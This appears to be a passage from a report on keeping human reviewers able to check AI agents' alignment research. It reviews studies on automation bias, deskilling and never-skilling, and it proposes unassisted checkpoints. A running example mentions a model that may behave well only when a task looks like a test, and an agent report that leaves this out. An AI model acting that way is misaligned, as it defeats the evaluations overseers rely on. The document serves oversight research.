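Goddard found two studies in which making people answerable for their decisions reduced automation bias. In a third, telling people they were accountable made no difference, but those who felt accountable made fewer errors. *Check the box!* also cites evidence from flight simulations that responsibility for overall performance or accuracy helps. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, so a second signature on a safety assessment may add very little.

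Formally assigning responsibility can also give false reassurance. As Margondai and colleagues report, Green examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight required of them. In alignment research, a reviewer may not learn for years, if ever, that an approved result was wrong, so a company could instead hold reviewers accountable for something it can see immediately, such as a written explanation of what they checked and what would have changed their verdict.

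A company could require reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's. In the deception project, the reviewer would look at the experiment's design and raw results, then write down what might explain the fall in false reports before seeing the agent's interpretation. If the agent had left out the possibility that the model behaves well only when a task looks like a test, the reviewer could still think of it without the agent's account in mind.

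There is little evidence that recording an answer before seeing the advice helps people keep correct answers. In the studies where people switched from right to wrong answers in 6% to 11% of cases, they had recorded an answer first, so doing this doesn't always stop people from abandoning a correct answer. But those studies didn't include a comparison group that saw the advice first, and that group might have ended up with wrong answers more often. Recording a first answer does at least show when reviewers change their minds, and a company could ask them to explain each change.

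Forming a judgement first also takes longer, because the reviewer redoes much of the interpretation. No company could spend that time on every method its agents try, but the extra hours are worth spending on the few results on which a safety assessment depends.

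## Whether experts lose skills they stop using

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A reviewer who has forgotten what a faulty scoring script looks like will miss one even if they read every line carefully. Nobody seems to have measured deskilling in alignment researchers. The best evidence comes from pilots, who have worked with automation for decades, and from doctors who recently began using AI.

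### Pilots without their computers

Modern airliners have an autopilot that moves the controls, a navigation computer that follows the route, and a warning system that checks the instruments for faults. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well pilots could still fly without these systems. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. The researchers switched off different systems and counted the errors that would matter on a real flight. A second pilot carried out orders but gave no advice.

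The pilots could still steer, although only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls) switched off. When the pilots flew that way towards the airport, they strayed from their assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions, from their altitude on 5 and from their speed on 7. With everything automated, the figures were 0, 1 and 4.

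Navigation went much worse. Without the computer, the pilots had to follow a chart and use older radio equipment, which none of them still practised with. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the lowest permitted altitude, and seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land has to abandon the approach. Nearly all of them still remembered how to operate the radio equipment, but they had lost track of where they were and what should happen next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work".

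The researchers also turned off the fault warnings and made three instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 left their assigned altitude because they followed its reading. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar faults.

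In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and then stopped them from flying for four months. The trainees' control of the aircraft held up well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Control may last longer because pilots practise it until it becomes automatic.

The airline pilots hadn't stopped flying, though. Their job includes following the route while the computer navigates, which should give them practice. Casner and colleagues asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Supervising a machine may therefore maintain a skill only if the supervisor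 keeps thinking through the task.

This part of the evidence is weaker. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and general inattentiveness could explain both the daydreaming and the errors. Nobody had tested these pilots when they navigated by hand every day, so some may never have been very good at it. The 1971 experiment did train people to a known standard first, and it found the same difference between steering and thinking.

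### A fall in detection in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

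Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But the researchers couldn't randomise patients between the two periods, and there was no comparison centre without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or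 had less time. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent looking. That data would have helped to test Osmani's suggestion.

The patients differed too. The later group was younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and included more men, which makes them more likely. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain.

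In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, compared with 28.4% of examinations before they had any AI. They may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up for only half of the loss. The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the later detection rates both with and without AI.

The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women started much higher, so an unusually good three months followed by more normal ones could explain part of their drop. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that began with the highest rates.

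Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Unaided performance can drop within a single session. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on a reading comprehension task solved 76% of the last three problems after losing access to it, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 89%. The AI users also skipped more problems. They are unlikely to have lost reading skill that quickly, so they had probably stopped trying as hard. This doesn't happen on every task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and showed neither a loss nor a gain in skill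 afterwards.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. The fall would then be due to complacency that persisted when AI was unavailable. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma goes unnoticed, but it does affect the remedy. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully needs a change of habit, while one who has forgotten how to search needs retraining.

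### No significant loss in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven were less experienced. The trial found no significant loss of skill in either group after the AI was removed.

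| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Past records from before and after AI arrived | Planned trial in three phases, without randomisation |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the later unaided work | On days without AI, while using it on other days | After AI use had ended |
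| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors' detection rate | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a detection after AI was introduced with the odds before. A value of 1 means no change, and a lower value means the odds fell.

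Pedersen and colleagues planned their sample to detect a five-point improvement, but it could also have revealed a large loss. If the experienced doctors' true rate had fallen by six points, as in Poland, the trial would have had roughly a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. If it had fallen by three points, the chance would have been only about one in three. (Both figures treat the procedures as independent, so they are slightly optimistic.)

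The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Their confidence intervals overlap at odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89, which would mean a loss of roughly two to five percentage points for a doctor who starts at 28%. If AI had the same true effect in both countries, results at least this far apart would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations. If doctors became worse only at spotting small growths, the change would show up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

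Neither group of Norwegian doctors provides a clear test of deskilling. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI (26.7%) than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back only to 36.3%. But they were still learning, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

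Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might last only as long as doctors keep using AI. If so, the Polish study's timing is more relevant to alignment research, because reviewers will go on using AI every day and will need their own judgement between uses.

Together, the studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill after a few months of AI use, though a smaller or temporary loss is possible. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating".

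There is little evidence about longer periods. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection without it held steady. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. In contrast, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when they lost it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

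### Skills that reviewing doesn't practise

AI takes over much less of a colonoscopy than of a research project. The doctor still moves the camera and looks at the whole image, whereas someone reviewing AI research may never touch the experiment. In this respect alignment researchers are more like the accountants, or like pilots whose computer navigates. Pilots' skills are also more relevant than the doctor's, because keeping track of a situation and diagnosing a fault are more like checking research than spotting a growth on a screen is.

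Reviewing does exercise some research skills. In the deception project, for example, the reviewer has to question the experiment's design and think of other explanations for the result, so someone who reviews every week practises both. But a reviewer who only agrees with an AI checker's analysis is in the same position as the pilots who were supposed to be following the route.

Other skills come mainly from running experiments. When a training run produces nonsense, a researcher has to guess the cause, test the guess and try again. When an agent runs the experiment, it does all this before the researcher sees its report. Researchers also learn to recognize when a result is too good to be true, usually by getting excited about a few results and then finding the bug behind them.

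Suppose a researcher runs 100 experiments a year, finds a serious mistake in 20 of them, and learns from each one what a false result looks like. If an agent runs the experiments instead and fixes 18 of the mistakes before writing its reports, the researcher reviewing those reports can learn from at most two, and only by catching both. A better agent would leave even fewer. Reading the logs of failed runs would restore some of these lessons, but it is poor practice in finding mistakes if the logs already identify them.

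The altimeter test suggests what a loss of these skills might look like. Every pilot noticed the problem, but five didn't check the other altimeters. A reviewer who is out of practice might feel uneasy about a two-thirds drop in deception but not think to count the blank replies.

A skill can also go out of date without fading. Radio navigation still works the way it did when the pilots learned it, but new language models appear every few months and fail in new ways. A reviewer who last ran experiments two years ago could remember perfectly how models behaved then and still miss a problem that only newer models have.

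Alignment researchers have a big advantage over pilots because a company usually knows weeks in advance that it will need a safety assessment, while a pilot with a broken instrument needs the right skill within seconds. If lost skills come back quickly, reviewers could use some of those weeks to practise by running experiments themselves. Nobody has tested how long research skills take to recover, and reviewers would first have to realise that they needed the practice.

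### What engineers say about their own skills

Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some said they were losing skills. One reported "for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but didn't expect to need those skills any more. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. A third said that engineers who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and learn how the system works by reading it. Claude goes straight to the problem, so they learn less about the system.

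People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it, a problem Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". One employee worried much more about this problem than about no longer being able to do the work alone.

These are self-reports, not measurements of skill. The responses weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The interviews date from August 2025, when Claude was far less capable and more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. People have presumably practiced less since then. The survey covered engineers and researchers across the company, so it doesn't show whether alignment researchers feel the same way.

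In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, other developers who use AI at work also say they feel they are losing their ability to do their jobs. A developer who dislikes AI may exaggerate the damage, but *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice how much skill they have lost, and often play it down. The study therefore asked writers how much they still practised, which people can probably report more accurately.

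### The case for letting some skills go

Losing a skill can be worthwhile if people use the time saved to learn something more valuable. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding how to handle each growth. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and they recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately.

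Evidence from earlier technologies partly supports this view. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. They add that generative AI could have a different effect, because a language model, unlike a calculator, can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

Some engineers at Anthropic described taking on kinds of work they had previously avoided, and one said that testing ideas faster had accelerated their learning. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. One engineer objected to the idea of getting rusty, saying it assumes that people will someday go back to writing code by hand.

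That objection is a good one when the only reason to keep a skill is to do the old job again. In alignment research, people also need the skill to check the agents, even if they never go back to writing the code. But they don't need all of it. A reviewer who forgets the commands for starting a training run has lost very little, and may have become a better reviewer if they used the time to learn how models recognise tests.

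People don't necessarily use the time that automation saves them as intended. Cockpit automation was meant to give pilots more time to follow the flight, but some used it to think about something else. Anthropic couldn't tell from its survey what its staff did with the time they saved.

It is also hard to know in advance which skills are safe to lose. One Anthropic employee reported losing only less important skills, such as making charts. But in the deception project, a simple chart of reply lengths would have shown that 240 replies were empty.

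## Whether newcomers ever acquire the skills

Someone who joins the field after agents have taken over the experiments may never learn to spot a faulty scoring script. Researchers in medical education call this never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, suggests that it is harder to notice than deskilling, because tests for a decline in skill only work on people who once had the skill. The paper adds that there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in medical trainees.

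Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who learned by running experiments, and each catches 60% of errors. Four of them leave every year, and their replacements, who have only ever supervised agents, catch 30%. The average catch rate falls to 54% after one year and 30% after five. Retesting each reviewer every year would not reveal the decline, because no individual reviewer gets worse. The company would have to compare its newcomers with earlier newcomers at the same stage, which requires test results from before the agents arrived. If the senior reviewers take the hardest reports, the company might notice very little until the last of them leaves, and by then nobody can train the replacements.

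In a growing field, the average can drop before anyone leaves. If the same company hired 20 such newcomers at once, its average would immediately fall to 45%.

Nobody has measured this in alignment research. The evidence comes from programmers, school students and paid volunteers, most of whom spent about an hour or less on the task.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

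According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average. That difference could easily be due to chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

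The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall one. A plausible explanation is that the typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some of those errors were only typos, but fixing others required an understanding of how Trio works, which the quiz then tested.

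More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced alignment researchers may therefore have the same problem with each new kind of model if agents run all the early experiments on it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

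| What they used AI for | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answering a question or two, then writing all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Finding and fixing errors, or checking the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Writing code and explaining it in the same reply | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
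| Answering questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. The 86% comes from only two people. The participants chose these habits themselves, so the gap doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. A developer who already understands this kind of programming can ask better questions about it and will probably also do better on the quiz. Researchers would have to assign the habits at random to find out whether they make a difference.

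Working more slowly didn't seem to be enough. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it in.

The assistant in this experiment was a chatbot, and an agent leaves people even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent's users built more accurate games in less time but understood their code much less well. Even the seven who approved the agent's changes one file at a time scored lower on comprehension than the average chatbot user. This is discouraging for the idea that newcomers can learn mainly by reviewing, although understanding one program isn't the same as acquiring a lasting skill.

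The agent also hid differences in ability from anyone who looked only at the finished games. Among the chatbot users, students who had done better on a test of web programming built better games. Among the agent's users, weaker students built games as accurate as those of stronger students, though the weaker students understood the code less well.

### Working alone after having help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three experiments. In the last, on reading, people did worse after losing access to AI. In the first, some people worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 and others worked on them alone, and then everyone was given three more to do alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

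That comparison was unfair because the exclusion rules removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those with AI. The researchers had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and even someone who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they therefore based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), which is still unlikely to be chance. The difference in skipping shrank to 10% against 7%, which could be chance.

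In the second experiment, people who said they mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who ignored the AI solved 89%. All three groups had done about equally well on the first test. But the comparison group, which never had AI, solved only 77%, so avoiding AI can't explain the 89% score. The people who ignored the AI may have been more determined to begin with, and those who asked for answers less determined.

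These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the participants' pay didn't depend on getting anything right. The experiments can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether it would be as large in someone who badly wants to become a researcher.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied people who were still improving at a task. The 124 participants solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point, with a larger deduction for some participants than for others.

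All the groups improved on average. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. That is the order to expect if help gets in the way of learning. But even if help had no effect, the cheap-help group would fall this far behind the group without AI about one time in ten.

Wu and colleagues then used people's performance in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone at the end. For people who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by an average of 0.22 objects per minute, about 6% of their actual rate, while for everyone else it was slightly too low. The overestimate is small, but each request gave away only one position out of six. When an agent runs a whole experiment, the result is probably a much worse guide to what the newcomer supervising it could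 do alone.

People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. How often they asked had no clear relationship with improvement. Participants again chose for themselves how long to think, and the interval around the estimate for thinking time only just excludes zero.

### A tutor that holds back the answer

The best evidence that the design of the AI matters comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students mathematics exercises, then tested them without help. During the exercises, some students had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chat with GPT-4, and some had a GPT-4 tutor. Teachers supplied the tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and the researchers instructed it to give hints rather than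 answers.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the estimates behind this table. Scores are out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor removed almost all of that harm, but its students did no better on the exam than students with a textbook, even though they had scored more than twice as high in practice.

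The students couldn't tell how much they had learned. Those who used the ordinary chat didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought it had improved their exam scores. New researchers may be just as poor at judging their progress.

The tutor differed from the ordinary chat both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them. The ordinary chat answered correctly only about half the time, so its users might have learned its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that students asked for the answer and skipped the thinking. The fraction experiments support this explanation, because people did worse afterwards even though the AI in those experiments had every correct answer.

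Some AI tutors have done better than ordinary teaching. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes another study, in which a person approved the messages of an AI tutor called LearnLM. Its students had a 66% success rate on later, harder topics, compared with 61% for students with human tutors and 56% for students who received fixed hints.

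These tutors taught subjects with known answers. Nobody can give a tutor the solution to an open problem in alignment, but much of new researchers' early work isn't on open problems.

### The junior tasks that teach people to find errors

*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) points out that a doctoral student's work both produces research and trains the student. Three tasks often given to junior researchers seem especially useful for learning to find errors.

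**Replication** means repeating someone else's experiment to see whether the result holds. A newcomer who tries to reproduce the fall in false reports from 30% to 10%, but only gets the rate down to 25%, has to work out which experiment is wrong, and in the process learns which details write-ups tend to leave out.

**Debugging** their own scoring scripts teaches newcomers what to check in other people's.

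Running baselines means measuring what happens without the new method. Newcomers often find that a simpler method does nearly as well, which teaches them to ask for the comparison when a report lacks one.

All three tasks are also easy to delegate to AI. A replication has a published number to match, a bug is fixed when the program gives the right output, and a baseline is the kind of well-specified experiment that Anthropic says Claude already carries out as well as skilled people. The same clear criteria make these tasks good exercises, because newcomers find out within days if they were wrong, whereas someone who chooses a poor research question may not find out for a year.

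*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) gives an example from social science. To estimate a policy's effect, researchers often compare the change in a place that adopted it with the change in a place that didn't. This works only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the policy. According to the paper, a student who has worked through such a case by hand can see when AI-written code tests that assumption wrongly, unlike a student who only knows how to run the software. The paper argues this rather than measuring it, but the claim fits the gap that Shen and Tamkin found on debugging.

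### What fellowships and employers report

In late 2025 MATS, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship for new alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior engineers do, because they notice when the AI's code is badly designed. They said junior engineers often accept it uncritically and produce code that someone has to rewrite. These are impressions, and junior engineers wrote bad code before AI too, so the interviews don't show that AI has made newcomers worse.

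The organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They expect to need more people with research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. They may therefore cut the junior jobs in which people have usually developed research taste. They also have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they prefer to hire people who need little supervision.

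Hiring has already changed in other fields. In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani cites research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 16% relative fall in employment up to October 2025 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI.

*All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026) describes the summer of 2026 at a mathematics research programme for undergraduates in Duluth, Minnesota, where ten students each spent nine weeks on an unsolved problem and could use AI. The mathematicians observe that an expert may quickly find the gap in an AI's proof, while a novice could spend a week checking technical details before finding it. Some students put a lot of work into unpromising conjectures that an AI had suggested. Others gave up too soon because an AI had called a problem difficult, and a few succeeded where an AI had said there was little promise. Some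 "edited" their papers by repeatedly asking an AI for errors and fixing them until it found none.

Only a minority of the students used AI often, though, and many solved difficult problems with little or no help from it. The programme had no comparison group, so the evidence consists of a few experienced teachers' observations.

The programme also had trouble finding suitable problems. ChatGPT 5.4 Pro solved eight of 20 candidates in advance, and the organisers discarded those on which it had made substantial progress. The remaining problems were harder than usual, and some students were frustrated by slow progress. Defant and colleagues now wish they had kept more of the discarded problems, since an AI's solution can be a starting point for further work. Alignment fellowships will probably also have to decide whether to keep projects that an AI can do. If a first project is meant as training,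 it doesn't matter much that an agent could have done it in an hour.

### Training that keeps the learning, and what it costs

A ban on AI is hard to enforce. The Duluth organisers rejected one partly for that reason, and in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway.

The organisers instead suggested that students make a reasonable effort, such as a day of solid thinking, before asking AI for help with a problem. Wu and colleagues' finding about time spent thinking alone weakly supports this. The next MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, or about 60 working days. A fellow who got stuck ten times and spent a day on each problem would use a sixth of the fellowship, although they would solve some of the problems in that time.

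An AI can also point out errors without fixing them. Hodges built an editor for the Duluth students that listed possible mistakes in a paper and left the students to decide how to handle each one. At least once it spotted a gap in a proof that might have taken a human reader several weeks to find. This takes little time, but a newcomer who always gets such a list never practises finding errors. The students should therefore look for errors themselves first, as Defant and colleagues recommend.

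*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that reproducing known results be a core part of research training, even when a model can already predict the outcome. Replications would suit a tutor like the one in Turkey, because a supervisor can give the tutor the correct result and the usual mistakes. A fellow who spent the first three weeks this way would produce nothing new for a quarter of the fellowship.

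Agents' logs could supply shorter exercises, though nobody seems to have tested this. A supervisor could show a newcomer a failed run up to the point where it went wrong, hide the agent's fix, and ask for a diagnosis. The bug would be real, the answer would usually be known, and each exercise might take an hour.

Another proposal is for senior engineers to sit with juniors and guide the agents together. This takes time from the people a company can least spare. A senior researcher who spent two hours a week with each of four newcomers would use a fifth of a 40-hour week and have less time to review the agents' work. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding agents should help developers keep learning as they work, which would take less of the seniors' time.

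Newcomers may not choose the slower way. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment recognised that they understood less with the agent and still preferred it. Employers are also tempted to skip training. The blog post *Junior engineers tragedy of the commons* points out that a company that trains juniors may lose them to one that hires only experienced people. In alignment research, donors partly address this by helping to fund fellowships such as MATS. But some of the organisations that MATS interviewed thought three months was often too short even to tell whether someone could work independently.

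The value of training newcomers depends on how long people will have to check AI research. If companies hand alignment over to AI within two years, today's experts will do most of the important checking, and keeping them in practice matters more than training anyone new. If people are still checking in ten years, most of the reviewers will be today's newcomers or people who haven't started yet. A company that doesn't know which to expect could give the slower training only to the newcomers it wants as future reviewers of safety assessments, and let the rest work with agents from the first day.

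## Unassisted checkpoints: testing people without the tools

An unassisted checkpoint is a scheduled test or review that people complete without AI help. It measures their unaided ability, which everyday results don't show. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes the same problem in software development and professional education.

### Running a checkpoint

Suppose a company wants to test the five people who review its agents' alignment research. It starts with the safety assessment and identifies which judgements could change the decision. If the assessment relies on the claim that training made the coding model more honest, the checkpoint should test whether reviewers can tell when an experiment supports such a claim.

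The company then needs cases that the reviewers haven't seen and whose answers it already knows. It could use old projects in which someone later found a mistake, results that another team has replicated, or sound reports in which a colleague has planted an error. About half the reports should be sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows that the catch rate alone can mislead. In the paper's model, a reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound reports tells flawed reports from sound ones as well as a reviewer who catches 79% and wrongly rejects 20%, and the two differ only in how readily they reject a report.

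The rules must also define "without AI", because search engines often put an AI answer at the top of the page and many code editors suggest the next line. Christoph Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that a test with access to sources measures a different ability from a closed-book test. The reviewers should have whatever they would have if the AI were unavailable, such as the raw transcripts and ordinary statistics software. They should probably work on a computer that can't reach an AI, since people don't always obey a ban.

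For each report, the reviewers give a verdict, say what the error is, and estimate the probability that they are right. Suppose two reviewers both judge 60% of the reports correctly, but one says "60% sure" every time and the other says "90% sure". The Brier score, a common measure of such estimates, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the cautious reviewer scores 0.24 while the confident one scores 0.33. The confident reviewer is the bigger risk because they won't know when to ask for help.

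The company repeats the test later with new cases. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days after a period of practice, and adding longer follow-ups for tools people use at work, so a company might test every six months. If the autumn cases happen to be harder than the spring ones, the reviewers will seem to have got worse. To prevent this, half the reviewers can take set A in spring and set B in autumn, and the others can do the opposite.

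Finally, everyone agrees in advance what will happen if scores fall. Gan and Gan describe a possible model, the American rules for nuclear reactor operators. An operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. A company could require each reviewer to check a minimum number of reports unaided, and temporarily pair anyone who checks too few with a colleague.

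The company has to act before scores reach the lowest acceptable level, because retraining takes time. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their ability every period and new training starts to help only after four periods. People then need about 1.37 times the minimum ability (1 ÷ 0.9³) when retraining begins. In their model, a team that must always catch at least 50% of errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of sound reports would have to begin retraining when it still caught about 60%.

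### A test, a live review or a first judgement

The test described above produces a score, but it also takes time from people who already have too much to read.

In a live review, people judge a real report without AI. This takes less extra work, because the company needs somebody to review the report anyway, and the case comes from current work. But nobody knows the right answer yet. If the unaided reviewer approves a report and the AI checker rejects it, somebody has to investigate before the company can tell which was right. Trattner also warns against withholding a tool from people who are making a real, high-stakes decision, so the usual review with AI should follow before anybody acts on the result.

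Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's, as suggested earlier, takes little enough effort that reviewers can do it every day. Some organisations already have similar rules. *Protecting Cognitive Integrity*, an internal policy of the AI policy organisation GPAI Policy Lab, tells staff not to begin any reasoning task by asking AI. Columbia University's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* requires students to write the first draft without AI, on the grounds that unused skills fade.

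A reviewer who knows that the AI's answer is coming may not try very hard, though, and judging first may not preserve much skill either. Trattner reports a study in which 552 Americans practised checking ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer straight away, and others had to look at the evidence and commit to a judgement first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth lower among those who had judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten claims is very little practice, and because the AI was always right, the study provides little evidence on whether judging first helps people resist wrong advice.

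### Two measures of what AI leaves behind

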